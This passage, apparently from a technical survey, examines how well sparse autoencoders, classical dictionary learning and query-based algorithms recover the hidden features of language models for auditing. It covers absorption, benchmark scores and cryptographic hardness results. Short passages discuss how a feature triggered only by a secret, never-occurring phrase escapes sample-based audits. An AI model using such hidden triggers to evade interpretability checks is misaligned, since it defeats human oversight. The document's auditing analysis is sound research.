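|---|---|---|---|
| *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* | Square and invertible | Order √m | One linear program per activation or pair |
| *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* | More features than dimensions, small overlaps | Order 1/(μ log m), and below √n | About N²m operations |
| Arora and colleagues | Small overlaps, n at most a constant times m | Order 1/(μ log m) | About nmN operations per update |
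| Barak and colleagues | Any overlaps, bounded number of features per dimension | A fraction m^(−δ) of all features | Polynomial, with a large exponent |
| Ma and colleagues | As above | A small constant fraction of all features | Polynomial, with a large exponent |

None of these sparsity-based guarantees is useful for the running case, although the kurtosis calculation suggests that recovery is easy there. The proofs cover many kinds of dictionary and allow some dependence between features, while the calculation assumes that the feature directions are random and the features are fully independent.

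### What theory promises for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have weaker guarantees than these algorithms. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study a simple kind whose decoder matrix is the transpose of its encoder matrix. They assume that features are independent and non-negative. They prove that using the true feature directions as the autoencoder's weights minimises the reconstruction error when the directions that share dimensions form opposite pairs or polygons.

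Even then, the latents can have the wrong values. For example, if three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the latents have values 0.5, 0.2 and 0. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the first feature is the strongest and the third is absent. Cui and colleagues call this "feature shrinking".

The reconstruction error is zero because the latents reproduce the activation (0.5, 0.2) exactly, but the squared error in the feature values is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Cui and colleagues derive a formula for the difference between these two errors in terms of the overlaps between the feature directions. They propose giving neurons that mix many features less weight in the reconstruction error.

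They also prove that as features become extremely rare, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error and the latents recover the feature values exactly. Tang and colleagues use the same limit, in which only one feature is active at a time, but the running case is far from it.

The theorem also requires every pair of feature directions to have a dot product of zero or less. Such directions create only negative interference, which a ReLU removes. But m dimensions can hold at most 2m such directions. At a width of 4,096, that is 8,192 features, less than 1% of the million in the running example.

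Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique when the autoencoder has exactly as many latents as features. With a ReLU, uniqueness seems to need another condition. For example, if four features in the plane have directions pointing up, down, left and right, four latents with those directions reconstruct every activation perfectly. Rotating the latents by 45° also gives perfect reconstruction, because each opposite pair reproduces the activation's component along its own line, but none of the rotated latents corresponds to a feature. Allowing only one latent to be active at a time would rule out the rotated solution.

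### When features depend on one another

The true features of a language model are unknown, but some indirect evidence suggests that these methods suit language. Klindt and colleagues describe two studies of word vectors. Honkela and colleagues applied independent component analysis to the vectors and found components that people could interpret. Faruqui and colleagues converted word vectors into sparse codes and asked people to spot the odd word out among words that a component grouped together. People averaged 71% accuracy with the sparse codes and 57% with the original vectors. However, a component that people can interpret may not be a feature that the model uses.

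Features are certainly not fully independent. "Christmas" and "December", for example, tend to occur together. The main theorem of *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* allows groups of features to occur together more often than independent ones would, but only by a constant factor. In the running case, two features that always fire together do so 10,000 times as often as independent ones would.

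Two features that always fire together can be impossible to separate even if their values vary independently. Barak and colleagues consider Gaussian values, for which rotating both feature directions within the plane they span does not change the distribution of activations.

Milder dependence can hide the kurtosis signal. Suppose half of all inputs have about 50 active features and the other half about 150, perhaps because some tokens carry more information than others. The variance of every reading then changes from input to input, which adds about 0.75 to the excess kurtosis in every direction, more than the 0.50 that comes from a true feature. An auditor can still compare directions with one another, but a test that only checks whether a reading is Gaussian will flag all of them.

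Hierarchies are a more serious problem. In the earlier example, the activation is w_1 for an ordinary dog and w_1 + w_2 for a border collie. Suppose that these two kinds of input occur with small probabilities q_1 and q_2. The fourth cumulant along a direction v is then approximately

q_1 (v · w_1)⁴ + q_2 (v · (w_1 + w_2))⁴

This is already a sum of two fourth powers, in the directions w_1 and w_1 + w_2, so tensor decomposition will return one feature for ordinary dogs and another for border collies. It will not return the true border collie direction, w_2. ℓ1 minimisation favours the same absorbed dictionary, so absorption is not only a side effect of the ℓ1 penalty or of poor training. With more data, the moment method would only converge more closely to this incorrect dictionary.

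### Dense and multidimensional features

Some features may be active on a large share of inputs. If such a dense feature takes values as large as those of rare features, it has a large variance, so principal component analysis can find it. If it has only the same variance as a rare feature, it is very hard to detect. For a Bernoulli-Gaussian feature with a fixed share of the variance, the excess kurtosis is proportional to (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that the feature is active. A feature that fires on half of all inputs therefore adds about 10,000 times less excess kurtosis than one that fires on one input in 10,000. A feature that is always active with Gaussian values adds none, and the moment-matching constructions described earlier extend this problem to some non-Gaussian values.

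The multidimensional features for which Shi and colleagues cite evidence cause a different kind of failure. Suppose that a model stores the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle, and that each day is equally common. The fourth moment is then the same in every direction within the circle's plane, as if the points filled the whole circle. A fourth-moment method can therefore find the plane but not the directions of the seven days within it, because the lowest moment that distinguishes those directions is the seventh.

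Tang and colleagues assume that each feature has a single direction and fires independently of the others, so their theory of sparse autoencoders does not cover these cases either.

### Unequal frequencies and the cost of rare features

In the running case every feature is equally common, but word frequencies in natural text roughly follow a power law, and features that track words and topics probably vary widely in frequency too. Suppose a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, with an average of 100 features still active per input. The few most common features would then be active on nearly every input, and the rarest on about one in 130,000.

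A feature with frequency p_i contributes about 3p_i m²/k² to the excess kurtosis along its own direction, while the background stays near 9/k. The feature's contribution exceeds the background only if p_i is greater than 3k/m², which means firing at least once in 56,000 inputs. Under the assumed power law, more than half of the million features would be rarer than this. The common features would also dominate the search, so the auditor would have to find and subtract them first, and any errors in their directions could hide rarer features.

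Rarer features also require more data. Observing every feature at least once takes about (1/p) log n inputs, as *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* notes, or 138,000 in the running example. The next table shows how many inputs an auditor needs to see a feature 100 times, and roughly how many a fourth-moment search needs to find its direction. It assumes the same interference as before, and the search estimates leave out constant factors.

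| How often the feature fires | Inputs to see it 100 times | Inputs for a fourth-moment search |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 | 1 million | 66 million |
| Once in a million | 100 million | 7 × 10^11 |
| Once in a billion | 100 billion | 7 × 10^17 |

With one activation per token, seeing a one-in-a-billion feature 100 times takes 100 billion tokens. This is possible but takes a lot of compute and storage. Running a model with ten billion parameters on that much text takes about 2 × 10^21 operations, or 23 days on the hypothetical machine. Storing the activations at two bytes per number would take about 800 terabytes. The fourth-moment search would need millions of times more text, because the amount it needs grows with the square of the feature's rarity.

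Even checking a proposed direction becomes harder when the feature is rare. Interference pushes the reading above 0.75 nearly once in a million inputs, so a feature that fires once in a billion inputs would have about a thousand false alarms for every real firing. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real firings.

An auditor who already knows the other features has a much easier way to find a missing one. The auditor decodes an activation and subtracts the known features' contributions. If the missing feature fired, this leaves a remainder that no sparse combination of the known features can account for. If the decoding is nearly exact, a single firing could be enough to reveal the missing direction. But sparse autoencoders usually leave part of every activation unexplained, and a small remainder from one rare feature would be hard to distinguish from ordinary error.

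All these methods require the feature to fire somewhere in the sample. If a feature fires on one token in a billion, it takes 4.6 billion tokens to have a 99% chance of seeing it fire at least once. If a feature responds only to a trigger that someone chose because it never occurs naturally, it won't fire on ordinary text, however large the sample.

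## What sparse autoencoders recover when the true features are known

A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers test recovery methods on artificial activations. They choose the feature directions, draw sparse feature values at random, multiply each direction by its value and add up the results. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the activations alone and compare its decoder columns with the true directions. Recovery ranges from almost complete to almost zero, and the failures have several causes.

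### Good reconstruction from wrong directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active per input. They tested four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct target for how many should be active. TopK keeps the 20 largest readings on each input, while BatchTopK keeps the largest readings across a whole batch, so some inputs get more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder contains nested smaller dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activations on its own.

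A feature counted as recovered if some decoder column had a cosine above 0.8 with it. Random columns would reach only about 0.35.

| Design | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 features of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

When all features were equally common, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would consider reasonably successful. Computational hardness cannot explain their failure, because TopK solved the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that strictly limiting the number of active features for each input leaves training fewer other ways to reconstruct the activations.

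TopK succeeded even though single inputs are hard to decode in this setting. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the interference on each reading has a standard deviation of about half a typical feature value, so a simple threshold would mark hundreds of absent features as active. Learning a feature's direction is easier because the interference averages out over many inputs.

In the second setting, the most common features fire once in 16 inputs and the rarest about once in 316,000. Each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. If recovery strictly followed frequency, TopK recovered features down to those that fire once in about 1,100 inputs, while the other designs reached only those that fire once in 30 to 40. The features that TopK missed would then account for about 1.4% of all feature activity.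 Missing them barely affects the reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on the autoencoder to learn them. Too little data may also contribute, since seeing the rarest features 100 times takes about 32 million inputs. An auditor could therefore miss a mechanism that rarely acts, because it is likely to involve rare features.

### Replacing the encoder but keeping the dictionary

An autoencoder can fail because its decoder has the wrong directions or because its encoder computes the wrong feature values from the activations. The encoder computes all the values in a single pass. Researchers call this amortised inference because the effort of training the encoder is spread over all later inputs. In 2024, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt drew attention to an "amortisation gap" between such encoders and methods that solve a new optimisation problem for each input. If this gap explained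 the poor recovery, an auditor could keep the decoder and replace only the encoder.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, from March 2026, tests this remedy. The replacement is FISTA, short for fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Given an activation h and a dictionary W, it finds the feature values f that minimise the Lasso objective:

½‖h − Wf‖² + λ‖f‖₁

FISTA starts with every feature value at zero. At each step it reduces the reconstruction error by adding ηWᵀ(h − Wf) to the feature values f, where η is a small step size. It then moves every value towards zero by ηλ and sets any value smaller than ηλ in magnitude to exactly zero. Momentum speeds this up by carrying each step a little further in the direction of the last change. Because the objective is convex, it eventually reaches the same minimum from any starting point.

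For example, suppose that two feature directions have a cosine of 0.6 and only the first feature is active, with value 1. The activation's dot products with the two directions are 1 and 0.6, so a simple encoder would wrongly assign 0.6 to the second feature. With η = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and no momentum, the method's first estimate is 0.45 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. As the first estimate grows, it accounts for more of the activation, and the second falls to 0.24, 0.19 and 0.14 over the next three steps and reaches zero at the tenth step. The first settles at 0.9, slightly below the true value of 1 because of the penalty.

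The main experiments use 50 to 10,000 features, of which 10 are active, with values between 0 and 1. During training, the first feature appears only with features from the first half of the list. Some tests combine it with features from the second half. The recovery score is the average correlation between the values of each learned latent and those of the one true feature paired with it, so 1 means perfect recovery up to scale.

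| Decoder | Dictionary | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's own encoder | Autoencoder's | About 0.15–0.4 |
| FISTA, starting from zero | Autoencoder's | About the same |
| FISTA, starting from the encoder's output | Autoencoder's | About the same |
| FISTA | Learned by alternating FISTA with dictionary updates | About 0.75–0.95, falling to 0.3 at 10,000 features |
| FISTA | True | At least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on new ones |

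FISTA therefore works well with the true dictionary but helps little with the autoencoder's. Tuning λ only slightly narrows the gap. At 5,000 features, the best setting raises the score for some autoencoders from about 0.25 to 0.4, while the true dictionary gives about 0.95. No inference method can make up the difference, because the autoencoder's decoder columns point in the wrong directions, even though their lengths are roughly right.

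At small sizes, autoencoders fail because of how they learn the dictionary. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the alternating method's score rises from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000, so the problem is solvable at this size. ReLU and TopK autoencoders reach only about 0.35–0.45 even with 100,000 samples, and JumpReLU gets worse with more data.

TopK is a partial exception. At 100 features, its decoder columns have an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA with this dictionary scores about 0.87 on new combinations, so the encoder seems to be TopK's larger problem at this size. Its dictionary is also a good starting point for the alternating method, which then reaches 0.94 within five rounds, compared with about 50 from a random start. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* is inconsistent about larger sizes. Its text reports that this advantage vanishes, but a figure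 caption gives TopK cosines above 0.9 at every size.

With 5,000 or more features, the alternating method fails too. The directions that it and the autoencoders find have average cosines of only about 0.2–0.35 with the true ones. Random directions would score about 0.3 if the width followed the rule used elsewhere in the paper, 2k ln(n/k), which gives about 124.

The failure at this size is more likely due to too little data than to computational hardness. The experiment used only 5,000 samples, so each of the 5,000 features fired about ten times. Ten firings per feature were also too few with 100 features, where the alternating method scored only 0.5. With as many directions as samples, even a perfect optimiser would return the trivial dictionary, which gives each activation its own direction, because a single latent pointing along the whole activation needs a value of only about 1.8, while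 the values of ten active features add up to about 5.

An auditor could collect more activations, but the alternating method takes a lot of computation. In the running case, 200 FISTA steps take about 3 × 10^12 operations per activation. For 100 million activations, one round would take nearly four days on a machine doing 10^15 operations a second, and 50 rounds would take about six months. The running time still grows only polynomially.

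Some encoder errors would remain even with a better dictionary. In one demonstration, three features share two dimensions, and the training data contain the first and second features together or the second and third together. An autoencoder with an extra encoder layer recovers these combinations almost perfectly. But when the first and third features appear together, it maps the activations onto combinations from the training data. Decoding each input separately avoids this error. An auditor looking for a mechanism that responds to an unusual combination of familiar features should therefore not rely on the encoder alone.

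### When a better fit means worse features

In the running case, an auditor would not know in advance that about 100 features are active per input. Choosing the number of active latents that best reconstructs the activations can favour the wrong dictionary. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them and dropped the rest. Bal then trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations and counted a feature as recovered if its best cosine similarity with any latent's direction was at least 0.90.

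| Latents allowed per input | Squared reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

As the limit on active latents rises from 4 to 13, the reconstruction error falls to about a thirtieth, but recovery of the true features collapses. On average only about one of the 22 features is active, so even a limit of four exceeds the number of active features in most inputs. With nine or more latents in eight dimensions, an autoencoder can reconstruct almost any activation from almost any set of directions, so sparsity no longer helps identify the right ones. This failure comes from setting the limit too high, and neither more data nor a faster optimiser would correct it. The earlier benchmark by Tang and colleagues showed a milder version of the same effect.

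A high cosine does not guarantee a useful latent either. Bal presented each feature alone and checked whether its matched latent became active. In the autoencoder limited to four latents, all 22 features had a match, but two of the matched latents stayed inactive. In the one limited to 13, three of the 18 matched latents stayed inactive. Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure of 77%, but this comes from an earlier run and is a share of all 22 features. Of the 17 features whose latents stayed inactive in that run, only one had a cosine above 0.90.

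The better autoencoder has two silent latents because the toy network stored some features in opposite directions and Bal's score ignores the sign of the cosine. A latent that points along one feature therefore also counts as a near-perfect match for the opposite feature, but it never activates for that feature because the encoder passes only positive readings. According to Bal, the matched latent cannot be used to monitor such a feature but can still steer it. In one case, setting the latent to a negative value raised the feature's output by 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

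This may reflect the matching more than the autoencoder. If no latent had fired for these two features, that alone would have added roughly 0.03 to the squared error, about three times the total error in the table. So other latents probably responded to them, and a match that accounted for sign might have found those latents. Still, the check takes little compute, and an auditor with example inputs for a known feature can run it before trusting a latent.

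### Correlations, hierarchies and absorption

Independent features with random directions are the easy case. Shi and colleagues describe a harder benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, some occur only when a more general feature is present, and feature frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, so they can recover at most a quarter of the features.

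In a later audit by Chanin, matched latents on this kind of data had average cosines between 0.56 and 0.79 with the true directions. Random directions would reach about 0.14, so the autoencoders had learned a lot, but few people would consider a cosine of 0.56 to be recovery. Autoencoders that pick one latent at a time, as matching pursuit does, recovered features poorly but still reconstructed the activations well, by using the interference between the true directions to reduce the error.

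Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that allowing too few active latents encourages latents that mix correlated features. For example, if "Christmas" and "December" usually occur together and only one latent may represent them, a direction between the two gives the smallest average error. Allowing too many active latents makes other mixtures possible, as in Bal's experiment. Chanin also found that the limit on active latents that gives the most accurate directions is different from the one that gives the most accurate firing.

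Absorption is the clearest failure on hierarchical features. In the earlier example, a "dog" latent stops firing on border collies because a more specific latent has taken over its part of the activation. Bal describes work by Chanin and colleagues that found the same pattern in language models, where a latent that seems to represent a concept does not fire on some inputs that plainly contain it. Changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

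Larger dictionaries can make absorption worse. SAEBench, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders on real language models, compared dictionaries with about 4,000 and 65,000 latents. The larger ones reconstructed activations better and their latents were easier to describe in words, but absorption increased for every design except Matryoshka. A small dictionary has no room for a border collie latent, so its dog latent must also cover border collies. Absorption comes from assuming that the sparsest explanation is right, not from the data or the optimiser, because the dictionary with absorption is the sparser one.

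Matryoshka autoencoders resist absorption because their smallest inner dictionary has to reconstruct the activations with only a few latents, which favours general ones. But they recovered almost none of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' test when all features were equally common. When frequencies varied, they found a few more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

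Networks trained on board games are a test case between artificial data and language models, because researchers know the state of the board at every move. In chess experiments by Shi and colleagues, linear probes classified board properties almost perfectly, scoring 0.98, so the information was present in the activations. When a single latent had to identify each property, the best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for autoencoders trained on a random network. The autoencoders may have missed some features, or the network may never have stored those properties along single sparse directions. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows the network's own features.

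### Disagreement between training runs

If a layer has one true dictionary and an algorithm reliably finds it, repeated runs should give the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose report that runs learn different features even when they differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. An auditor could therefore miss a feature in one run that would have appeared in another.

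Two autoencoders can disagree even when all their features are correct. Suppose that 16,384 features are equally easy to learn and that each autoencoder recovers a random 4,096 of them perfectly. On average, the two would share only a quarter of their features. In the running case, two perfect dictionaries with 65,536 latents each would share less than 7%. Combining several runs would then help, since each finds features that the others miss.

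When the settings are right and the dictionary is large enough, different training runs can recover the same features. Bal's autoencoders with four active latents recovered all 22 features with each of three seeds. With 13 active latents, the results were unstable. The original runs recovered about two of the 22 features on average, but the count was 18 when Bal repeated the training with stricter control over the order of calculations. Bal reports that the new procedure converged to different weights. This suggests that many dictionaries fit almost equally well, so small differences in training determine which one is learned.

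Agreement between seeds, however, is weak evidence that the features are right. If the absorbed dictionary is the best solution to the training objective, better optimisation will produce the same wrong dog feature from every seed.

An auditor also needs a rough count of the features to make the dictionary large enough. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates this count as the exponential of the Shannon entropy of activity across the latents, which is higher when activity is spread more evenly. In toy models, the resulting measure of superposition had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount. The measure therefore ranks these networks well, but it may still be off by a constant factor in all of them. It also gives little weight to rare features, because they contribute little activity.

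### What scores on real networks can tell an auditor

On real activations, researchers have to rely on indirect scores. To test how much these scores depend on learned directions, Korznikov and colleagues trained restricted autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One version froze the decoder at its random starting values, and another froze the encoder. A third, which they call soft-frozen, let each decoder column move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or more.

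The soft-frozen autoencoder performed nearly as well as the fully trained one on most tests. In one comparison, it explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for the fully trained one. To test interpretability, one language model described a latent in words and another used the description to predict which texts activate it. The predictions were right 88% of the time for soft-frozen latents and 90% for fully trained ones, compared with 50% for guessing. In a test of whether changing latents can edit one fact without affecting others, the soft-frozen autoencoder scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72.

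However, the soft-frozen latents could still move a long way towards true features while staying "close to random initialisation". A unit vector with cosine 0.8 to its starting direction can have cosine 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In this model's 2,304-dimensional space, almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to a random start. The result shows that these scores barely distinguish rough directions from better ones, but it does not show that training learns nothing.

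Completely frozen directions did worse on some tests, explaining only 58% of the variance and scoring 0.57–0.62 on the editing test. They matched full training, with an accuracy of 0.70, on a probing test that uses the single best latent for each concept, but among more than 70,000 latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Shi and colleagues add that the gap between frozen and fully trained directions widens when the probe can use five latents, and that frozen directions do markedly worse in a study by Makelov and colleagues of whether a few edits can control a known circuit. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

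Tests on known features also show, more directly, that benchmark scores can fail to track how well an autoencoder recovers the true features. In Chanin's audit, a standard probing score stayed above 0.99 while the average cosine similarity with the true directions varied from 0.56 to 0.79. To test another SAEBench score, Chanin built a perfect dictionary from 4,096 true features with their exact values. It scored lower than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

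Early users of sparse autoencoders chose them over classical dictionary learning partly because they doubted that it could handle very large datasets. A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes DB-KSVD, a faster version of KSVD, a twenty-year-old algorithm that alternates between estimating feature values and updating the dictionary. The researchers estimate that a simple implementation of KSVD would take more than 30 days to produce a useful dictionary for a language model, while DB-KSVD takes eight minutes.

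DB-KSVD was competitive with sparse autoencoders on six SAEBench measures. The Stanford researchers suggest that two methods this different may perform alike because both are close to the theoretical limit. But the restricted autoencoders also scored close to fully trained ones, so similar scores do not imply that either method has found nearly all the features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports that its own classical method averaged 95.8% accuracy on eight text-classification tasks with real activations from Gemma-2-2B, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for a probe on the raw activations. A probe can reach that accuracy without recovering any features, so these results don't show which method an auditor should trust to find an unknown feature.

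## What queries and weights reveal that activations do not

If a feature is zero on every input in the auditor's sample, no analysis of the sampled activations can find it. Its direction w_i enters an activation only through the product f_i w_i, so if f_i is always zero, any other direction would give the same data. This is a failure of identifiability, so more computing time does not help.

A feature might respond only to a secret phrase of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10^47 such phrases, so ordinary text will practically never contain the right one. Choosing the inputs doesn't help much if the network ignores every other phrase, because each query then rules out only one guess. Queries are more useful when many different inputs activate the feature, because the auditor can find some of them and work out what they have in common.

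### Recovering directions from chosen inputs

Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, proves that queries are enough for one broad class of functions. The function takes m numbers as input and adds up n one-dimensional responses:

f(x) = σ_1(v_1 · x) + … + σ_n(v_n · x)

Each v_i is a unit vector, and each response σ_i depends only on v_i · x. There may be more responses than dimensions. The auditor can choose any x and receives f(x) with an error of at most ε. For example, x could be an activation that the auditor inserts into a layer, and f(x) could be the effect on the network's output. The v_i are then the directions along which later layers read the activation, which may differ from the dictionary columns w_i, along which earlier layers write.

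The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- **Lipschitz responses.** If v_i · x changes by some amount, σ_i changes by at most L times that amount. Otherwise a response could be a spike too narrow for any query to hit.
- **A minimum angle.** The sine of the angle between any two directions is at least some positive number s. Otherwise the responses of two nearly identical directions could cancel.
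- **Small errors.** The query error ε must be below a threshold that shrinks only polynomially as the problem grows.

The auditor picks an accuracy ε′, a radius R and a failure probability δ. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in m, n, L, R, 1/s, 1/ε′ and log(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a sum of responses that is within ε′ of f(x) for every x of length up to R. It can also return a list of directions, each within ε′ of a true one up to sign. The list omits a true direction only if that direction's response stays within ε′ of a straight line between −R and R.

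Linear responses are an exception because they cannot be identified. The function x_1 + x_2 could come from two features along the axes or from one feature along the diagonal whose response has slope √2. Opposite directions also count as identical, so two features with opposite directions are recovered as one direction with a combined response.

The theorem covers some features that would never fire in an ordinary sample. Suppose ordinary inputs have independent standard Gaussian entries, and one response is zero until v · x reaches 10, then rises to 1 at 11 and stays there. This response is active on about one ordinary input in 10^23. But Liu's algorithm draws its queries from a much wider Gaussian. For this response, his analysis requires a standard deviation of at least about 170 per entry, so v · x exceeds 10 in nearly half of the queries.

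These wide queries also rely on strong assumptions, because f must be close to a sum of one-dimensional responses even at inputs far larger than normal. Many language models rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer, so making an activation 170 times longer would have almost no effect on the layer's response.

The same task can be hard when the auditor sees only random inputs and slightly noisy outputs. It can be hard even for a single response, such as Song and colleagues' periodic neuron cos(2πγ(x · u)). Liu also cites statistical-query bounds that grow exponentially with the smaller of m and n.

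With queries, an auditor can easily recover the periodic neuron's u up to an overall sign. If the auditor starts at x = 0 and changes only the first entry of x, the output oscillates γ|u_1| times per unit, which is twice per unit for γ = 128 and a typical |u_1| of 1/64. Repeating this for every entry of x gives the sizes of all the entries of u. Changing the first entry of x together with each of the others then shows which entries of u have the same sign as u_1. At m = 4,096, this takes queries along 8,191 lines.

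### Searching for tubes in Fourier space

With a million responses, queries along a line return all of them combined, so the algorithm has to separate them. Liu does this with the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector, which points in the direction the wave oscillates and whose length measures how rapidly it oscillates. A response σ(v · x) stays constant when x moves perpendicular to v, so it contains only waves with frequency vectors along v. The transform of f is therefore zero except on n lines through the origin, one for each direction v.

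This picture is slightly oversimplified, because f does not decay at large x and its transform may not exist. Liu therefore multiplies f by a bell curve of width ℓ, which blurs each line into a tube of width about 1/ℓ.

Checking every point of a grid in 4,096 dimensions is impossible, so the algorithm fixes one coordinate at a time. Goldreich and Levin used the same idea to find the important waves in a Boolean function. Suppose two directions in three dimensions are (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −2/3, 1/3), and each response contains waves of frequency 3. The waves' frequency vectors are (2, 1, 2), (2, −2, 1) and their negatives.

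The algorithm first tries every pair of values on a grid for the first two coordinates. For each pair, it estimates the Fourier mass, the total squared strength of the waves with those two coordinates. Apart from their negatives, only (2, 1) and (2, −2) have any mass. It then tries values for the third coordinate and finds 2 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Dividing (2, 1, 2) by its length gives the first direction.

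If several tubes looked the same in the first two coordinates, a candidate could branch repeatedly. Liu prevents this by choosing the coordinate axes at random, which very probably keeps the tubes apart in those two coordinates. Away from the origin, each pair of values is then close to at most one tube, so the pair has at most one continuation at every later step. The number of candidates therefore never exceeds the number of points on the first grid.

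The search leaves out a region around the origin, where all the tubes meet. The waves of a linear response lie in this region, so the algorithm cannot find them. Liu proves that a Lipschitz response that is not close to linear has a detectable amount of mass outside this region.

To estimate the mass, the algorithm queries f at pairs of points, multiplies the two outputs and a wave factor together, and averages over many pairs. When it tests the first three coordinates, the two points in each pair differ only in those three. Random data does not contain such pairs, since two random inputs in 4,096 dimensions differ in practically every coordinate.

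The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the dimension. If f stays between −1 and 1, Liu's bound implies that about 8.6 million pairs suffice to estimate the mass to within 1% of its largest possible total, with 99% probability. But if a million features share the mass equally, each has at most a millionth of that total, and estimating mass to that accuracy takes nearly 10^15 pairs by the same bound. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but for a model with ten billion parameters, one such estimate would take about 1,100 years on a machine doing 10^15 operations a second, and the search requires a great many.

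### Responses and features

Liu sees the theorem as a reason for optimism because it shows that features in superposition can be identifiable if the responses are nonlinear. That conclusion depends on treating each response direction as a feature. A ReLU network with one hidden layer is a sum of one-dimensional responses, one per hidden neuron. Since the nonlinear directions are unique under the theorem, the algorithm would return the neurons' input directions, merging any neurons that share one. If each neuron responds to several unrelated things, each recovered direction will also correspond to several unrelated things. An auditor with the weights could read the same directions from the first weight matrix.

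Another kind of query is a similarity comparison. *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback* (2025) considers an agent, such as a language model, that judges which of two activations is closer to a third. It gives tight bounds on the number of comparisons needed when the agent may construct the activations, and upper bounds for sparse features when the activations come from a fixed distribution. Its experiments include extracting dictionaries from sparse autoencoders trained on language models.

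Such comparisons may not determine the feature directions. One of the distances considered, the Mahalanobis distance, depends on the feature matrix only through its product with its transpose, and many dictionaries share that product, as with Gaussian features. The agent must also already know the right distances, so the method seems better suited to communicating a known dictionary than to finding a feature nobody has labelled.

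### When more layers defeat queries

Liu's function has one layer of responses. For deeper networks, there is strong evidence that no general query algorithm exists. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove this for ReLU networks of constant depth, assuming that at least one of two standard cryptographic problems, learning with errors and decisional Diffie–Hellman, is hard.

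The proof uses pseudorandom functions. Such a function takes a string of bits and a secret key and, in this proof, returns one bit. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a function whose outputs are coin flips, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. A learner that predicted the output at new inputs noticeably better than chance could make this distinction, so no efficient learner can predict that well.

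An auditor of a ReLU network can also query inputs that are not bits, and the proof has to show that these reveal nothing more than bit inputs do. The network first converts each real number to a bit according to its sign, so that (2.3, −0.7, 1.1) becomes 1, 0, 1. But ReLUs can only approximate the jump from 0 to 1 with a steep ramp. An input close enough to zero would therefore give a value between 0 and 1, and the network's response to it might leak information about the key.

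Another part of the network therefore checks whether any input number is on a ramp. If one is, this part subtracts enough from the result for a final ReLU to output 0. Anyone who can query the pseudorandom function on bits can work out the network's output for any real-valued query, so real-valued queries reveal nothing more. The learning problem is hard only if most ordinary inputs avoid the ramps. With 4,096 Gaussian numbers per input, each ramp must be about six millionths wide for 99% of inputs to avoid them all. Ramps this narrow require large weights, but the weights grow only polynomially with the length of the input.

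If pseudorandom functions exist with L hidden layers, no efficient learner using queries can learn ReLU networks with L + 2 hidden layers to a mean squared error of 1/16 on Gaussian inputs. For comparison, always guessing 1/2 for a random bit gives an error of 1/4. Under the Diffie–Hellman assumption, such functions exist with four hidden layers, so the result applies to networks with six or more.

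| Hidden layers | Random Gaussian inputs | Chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No general efficient algorithm known | Efficient algorithm for ReLU networks |
| 2 to 5 | Hard, if learning with rounding is hard | Open |
| 6 or more | Hard, if learning with rounding is hard | Hard, if decisional Diffie–Hellman is hard |

Learning with rounding is a variant of learning with errors in which rounding replaces random noise. Chen and colleagues say that closing the gap in the last column seems closely tied to an old question about how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be.

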